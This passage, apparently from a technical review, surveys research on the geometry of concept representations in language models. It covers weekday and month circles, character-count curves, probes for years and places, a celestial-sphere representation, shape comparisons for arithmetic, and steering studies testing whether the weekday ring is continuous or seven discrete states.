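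The comparison should include PCA, Isomap and a barcode of the raw activations, all with the same units and inputs. An untrained network given the same inputs would show how much of the shape comes from the inputs alone. Repeating the comparison with a small sample of units and added noise would show whether the methods help under conditions closer to a brain recording. The researcher should also move the activations along the recovered coordinate and check whether the network's output changes by the predicted amount.

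## Circles, spheres and other concept manifolds in language models

A network trained only on modular addition represents little else, but a large language model represents thousands of concepts with the same units. Researchers who want to study the shape of one concept's representation, such as that of the day of the week, first have to separate it from the others.

### Isolating one concept

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Studies of concept manifolds mostly use the residual stream at one layer and one token as the population vector.

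Superposition is the hypothesis that the contributions of different concepts simply add up in this vector. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, writes it as

x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η

Here z₁ might be the weekday and z₂ the year. Each φ turns a concept's value into a vector, and η is everything else. If only the weekday changed, x would trace the weekday's concept manifold. In ordinary text all the terms change at once, so the manifold is hard to see in the raw point cloud.

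The most common remedy is to average the activations of many prompts that share a value, which roughly cancels the other contributions, and then run PCA on the averages. Another is to train a supervised probe, which fits a map between activations and known values. A third is to use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary vectors are called features, and those that point in similar directions can be grouped without labels.

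Neuroscientists found the head-direction ring without using the animal's heading. Averaging and probing language model activations both require researchers to choose the variable in advance, as Beshkov and colleagues did when they averaged mouse visual responses at each known angle. Grouping features comes closest to unsupervised discovery, though someone still has to recognise what a group represents.

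### Days and months on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the features of sparse autoencoders trained on two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the principal components. In three of the GPT-2 groups, the weekdays, the months and the years of the 20th century lay in order around circles. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first held the overall strength of the signal. The full shape is closer to a cone, like the head-direction code in non-REM sleep.

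Engels and colleagues also scored 1,000 groups on whether a two-dimensional feature can be split into two simpler ones. A feature can be split if some rotation of the axes gives two independent coordinates, or two that are never active together. A ring meets neither condition, since knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

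To test whether models use the circles, researchers gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly. The researchers then fitted a circle to the activations at the starting day or month. They moved the activation to the point on the circle for a different day or month and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

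This is good evidence that the model gets the starting day from the plane. It is weaker evidence that the model adds by rotating around the circle, because any method of finding the answer needs the starting day. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it got 8 of 49 weekday questions right, which is about chance.

### Counting characters

Documents such as old emails often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the breaks, a model has to track how many characters are on the current line, although its input consists only of tokens. If the line has 42 characters and the limit is 50, a space and "tin" still fit, but a space and "aluminum" don't.

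Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They averaged its layer-2 activations at each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of their variance. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one but a linear dimension of about six, just as a ring of neural activity spans extra dimensions when tuning curves are narrow. A linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but this doesn't show that the curve is straight, because high accuracy requires only that the curve keep advancing in some direction.

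Gurnee and colleagues used unusually specific interventions. Deleting the subspace that holds the curve had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. They also worked out part of the mechanism. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to a similar curve for the line width, so that the two match when a certain number of characters remain.

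The same curve can appear at a different stage in another model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found a smooth spiral in Gemma 3 4B only at layers 18 to 22. In early layers, the averages formed a line compressed at its far end. Yet the subspace had a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5, before the spiral was visible, so the layer where the curve is clearest may not be the one where the subspace has the most causal effect.

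### What a sparse autoencoder does to a ring

Two dictionary vectors and their opposites would be enough to reach any point in a plane, but most points on a ring would then need two active features at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues argue that the autoencoder is likely to learn many vectors pointing in different directions around the ring. If it uses only the nearest vector for each point, seven evenly spaced vectors leave an error of up to sin(180°/7), or 43% of the radius, and 20 vectors leave up to 16%. The number of features therefore depends on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, so finding a handful of discrete features is poor evidence that the model itself has a handful of discrete states.

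Ten features, each active over its own range of character counts, rebuilt the whole character-count curve with only slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells. But they note that a computation that is one rotation of a curve becomes a large number of interactions when described in terms of features.

The evidence is weaker for other ordered quantities. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) found features in two Gemma 2 models that respond to particular depths of nested brackets. For the order of magnitude of a number, the features' tuning curves were erratic, even though a linear probe could partly decode the magnitude. Bassi and Tomar also warn that averages hide the spread of individual activations. In their bracket result, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, so the single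 axis that holds over 90% of the variance may mostly separate depth 0 from the rest.

Features also change between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two autoencoders, with different random seeds, on the output of one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Features that matched a single neuron reappeared 83% of the time, and other features only 1.2% of the time. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that some of the unstable features may cover a manifold that gets divided differently in each run. That would make a single feature unreliable but leave the group useful. So far, autoencoders seem better at locating a concept manifold than at describing its shape.

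### Years, places and the night sky

An ordinary probe for release dates looks for a direction along which the year increases steadily. Modell's manifold probe also learns which functions of the year the activations express best. It minimises

Σ [f(z) − w·x − b]²

over the function f, the direction w and the constant b, with penalties against overfitting. The function must have a mean of zero and a variance of one, since otherwise f = 0 would win. The probe then looks for a second function uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Attaching a direction in activation space to each function gives the manifold.

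Modell fitted the probe to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. After a rotation to make them easier to interpret, the functions of time roughly separated decades, and many of the functions of place picked out single states. The five functions of time had R² values between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out titles, so the labels alone didn't create the structure. Adding a vector from the time manifold to the activation at a title's last token shifted the model's stated release year towards the chosen one, with some success up to about layer 15 and none from layer 20 on. The probe fits a smooth function of the year, so it returns an unbroken curve even if the activations form clusters with gaps between them.

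In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) gave seven models 25 prompts about what lies near each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They used linear regression to predict each object's position on the celestial sphere from the top eight principal components, leaving that object out of the fit. In six models, the predictions explained up to 65–85% of the variance at the best layers, with median errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for random guessing.

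Distances between the models' activations had no component that would indicate a flat star chart. Such a chart has a cut where the sky's version of longitude jumps from 360 degrees to 0, so neighbours on either side of the cut would be far apart.

The evidence for the sphere is weaker than for the character-count curve. Regression finds three directions that match the sky's coordinates, but it doesn't show that the middle is empty, and nobody counted the voids. Constellations lay further from the centre than stars did. With more general prompts, such as those about an object's age or discovery, the signal nearly vanished from the top eight components. There were also no interventions to test whether the models use the sphere. It isn't clear what the sphere is for, because models that reason before answering, including the one without a clear sphere, could state most objects' coordinates to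 within 1 degree.

### Comparing shapes for arithmetic

Most of these studies fit one shape and report that it fits well. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) compared several shapes in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*. They examined the activations of GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B at the equals sign of two-digit additions and multiplications. For each quantity in the calculation, such as a digit or a carry, they calculated how probable the activations were under each shape, averaged over all the ways of orienting and scaling it. This average, the Bayesian evidence, penalises unnecessary flexibility in a shape.

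Out of 1,457 combinations of model, layer, quantity and preprocessing, a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) won 1,208, a torus won 230 and a plain circle won four. To win, a shape had to beat a smooth cubic curve by a factor of about 150.

Each quantity has a single value, so the candidate is a curve drawn on a torus with two periods. The activations don't have to cover the surface, so this differs from the torus that grid cells form. A cubic can't follow a digit that repeats every ten, so the huge margins rule out the cubic but don't show that the winning shape is correct.

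Kumar and colleagues then tested whether each shape belongs to the quantity itself or comes from a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape found for the digit may belong to that product instead. They removed the directions of related quantities and repeated the comparison. The evidence for the shape over the cubic grew in only 253 of 1,330 cases (19%). Deleting the shape's directions affected the answer about as often in those cases as in the others. Only 46 cases passed every test: a readable quantity, a well-supported shape, a shape not inherited from a related quantity, and an effect on the answer. The count depends on strict thresholds and on the list of related quantities, but it suggests that a good fit alone is far from enough for an explanation.

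### Is the week a ring or seven points?

A model could place the days of the week around a circle without having any state for the times between them, such as Monday evening. Early evidence suggested that the circle was continuous. Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's activations for "very early" on a given day shifted towards the previous day, and those for "very late" shifted towards the next.

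In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer-28 activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's average output probabilities, then compared the distances between answers on one curve with those on the other.

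| Concept | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation with output distances, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They also steered the model from one value to another. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted the probability smoothly through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent.

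The correlations and a barcode of the averages both use only the averages, so neither can show what lies between them. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 have neighbours 0.87 apart and are at most 1.95 apart. Their loop bar runs from 0.87 to 1.95, a ratio of 2.25, which passes the √2 test for Rips artefacts. This bar reflects only the cyclic order of the days, so it would be identical whether the individual activations filled the whole ring or formed seven tight clusters. A barcode of individual activations could in principle tell the difference, because seven clusters would add six long bars for separate pieces.

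Smooth steering is also weaker evidence than it looks. Layer 28 of a 32-layer model is close to the output, so its activations translate fairly directly into scores for each next token. Suppose that at the average activation for Monday, the token "Monday" scores 10 and "Tuesday" scores 6, and that these scores are swapped at the average for Tuesday. If the scores change linearly between the two averages, both are 8 at the midpoint, and the odds of "Monday" over "Tuesday" shift smoothly from about 55 to 1, through even, to about 1 to 55. This happens even if the model never produces the midpoint activation without steering. Probability moves to Tuesday and then Wednesday partly because the steering curve runs through their averages in that order.

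Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the arcs directly in *Spokes, Not a Ring*. They drew the same kind of curve through the seven averages at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B and steered around it at constant speed. The output now changed in steps, moving little near each day and rapidly between days. When they repeated this on the arithmetic prompts of Wurgaft and colleagues, steering at the weekday token again gave steps, but steering at the answer position in layer 28 gave a smooth change.

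They also measured how strongly a tiny push at layer 2 affects layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these low regions extended inwards and outwards like spokes. Sensitivity to pushes along the ring was 3.7 times higher between days than at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times higher in Mistral 7B and only 1.3 times higher in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, it was only 1.12 times higher between days in Llama and about the same in GPT-2 XL. Earlier studies had found low sensitivity around activations that models produce naturally, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this link isn't firmly established.

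Next they looked for inputs that would fall between the days on the ring, starting with clock times in sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday." If the ring ran continuously through the week, a full day would cover about 51 degrees. Changing the clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, equivalent to about three hours, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation due to the hour lay outside the plane of the ring.

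Steering confirmed that the model represents the hour separately from the weekday ring. In sentences where a time came next, moving the weekday activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation the same distance along the direction that separates "late" from "early", with that direction's component along the ring removed, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

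Prompts with an uncertain day didn't fill the arcs between days with activations either. For prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near the spoke for one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. For neighbouring days, the two clusters were too close to separate cleanly, so this test is least informative for the shortest arcs.

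Finally, they took 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The raw activations for a single day were scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. A barcode of this cloud might have shown neither a ring nor seven clusters. They then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 and left seven clusters with few points between them. The surrounding text mostly moves all seven days together without rotating the ring.

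Every excerpt ended in the name of a day, which makes seven clusters more likely. A harder test would use text that implies a moment between two days, without a day's name at the token where the activation is read. Even so, Gupta and colleagues reproduced both earlier findings and explained why neither requires a continuous ring, so seven discrete states currently describe the weekday circle better.

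The result may not extend to other concepts. Character counts have 150 closely spaced values, two features are usually active at once, and probes for the count are typically off by about five characters. Neighbouring counts therefore overlap, and real inputs fall along the whole length of the curve. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

### Circles from word statistics

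Karkada and colleagues argued in 2026 that symmetry in the statistics of language is enough to produce shapes such as the circle of weekdays, so a model doesn't need to understand time to form one. According to Wurgaft and colleagues' summary of this work, the training text already contains the similarities between days, and these shape the model's activations.

A small calculation shows why symmetry leads to a circle. Suppose the similarity between two days' contexts depends only on how far apart they are in the week: 1 for the same day, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 for days one, two and three apart. The eigenvectors of this table are sines and cosines, as for the 12-point ring, and the eigenvalue for waves that circle the week k times is

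1 + 2[0.6 cos(2πk/7) + 0.4 cos(4πk/7) + 0.3 cos(6πk/7)]

This is 1.03 for k = 1, 0.39 for k = 2 and 0.28 for k = 3, and each value applies to one sine and one cosine. After centring, the first two principal components account for 61% of the variance and place the days in order around a circle. For ordered values that don't wrap around, such as ages, a similar calculation gives an arc like that of the 12-point chain.

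The calculation involves seven words and nothing between them, which fits the seven clusters. It would also explain how GPT-2 can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic. But how a shape arose doesn't settle whether a model uses it. The interventions on weekdays and character counts show that models can read information from shapes like these. However, Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle but doesn't use the circle to compute the answer.

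The same explanation might apply to the night sky, since texts that mention one star often mention its neighbours. Berdnikov and Liokumovich chose prompts about proximity partly for this reason, but they leave open how well word statistics account for the sphere. One way to test this would be to build a map from co-occurrence counts alone and check whether it contains the same errors as the models' maps.
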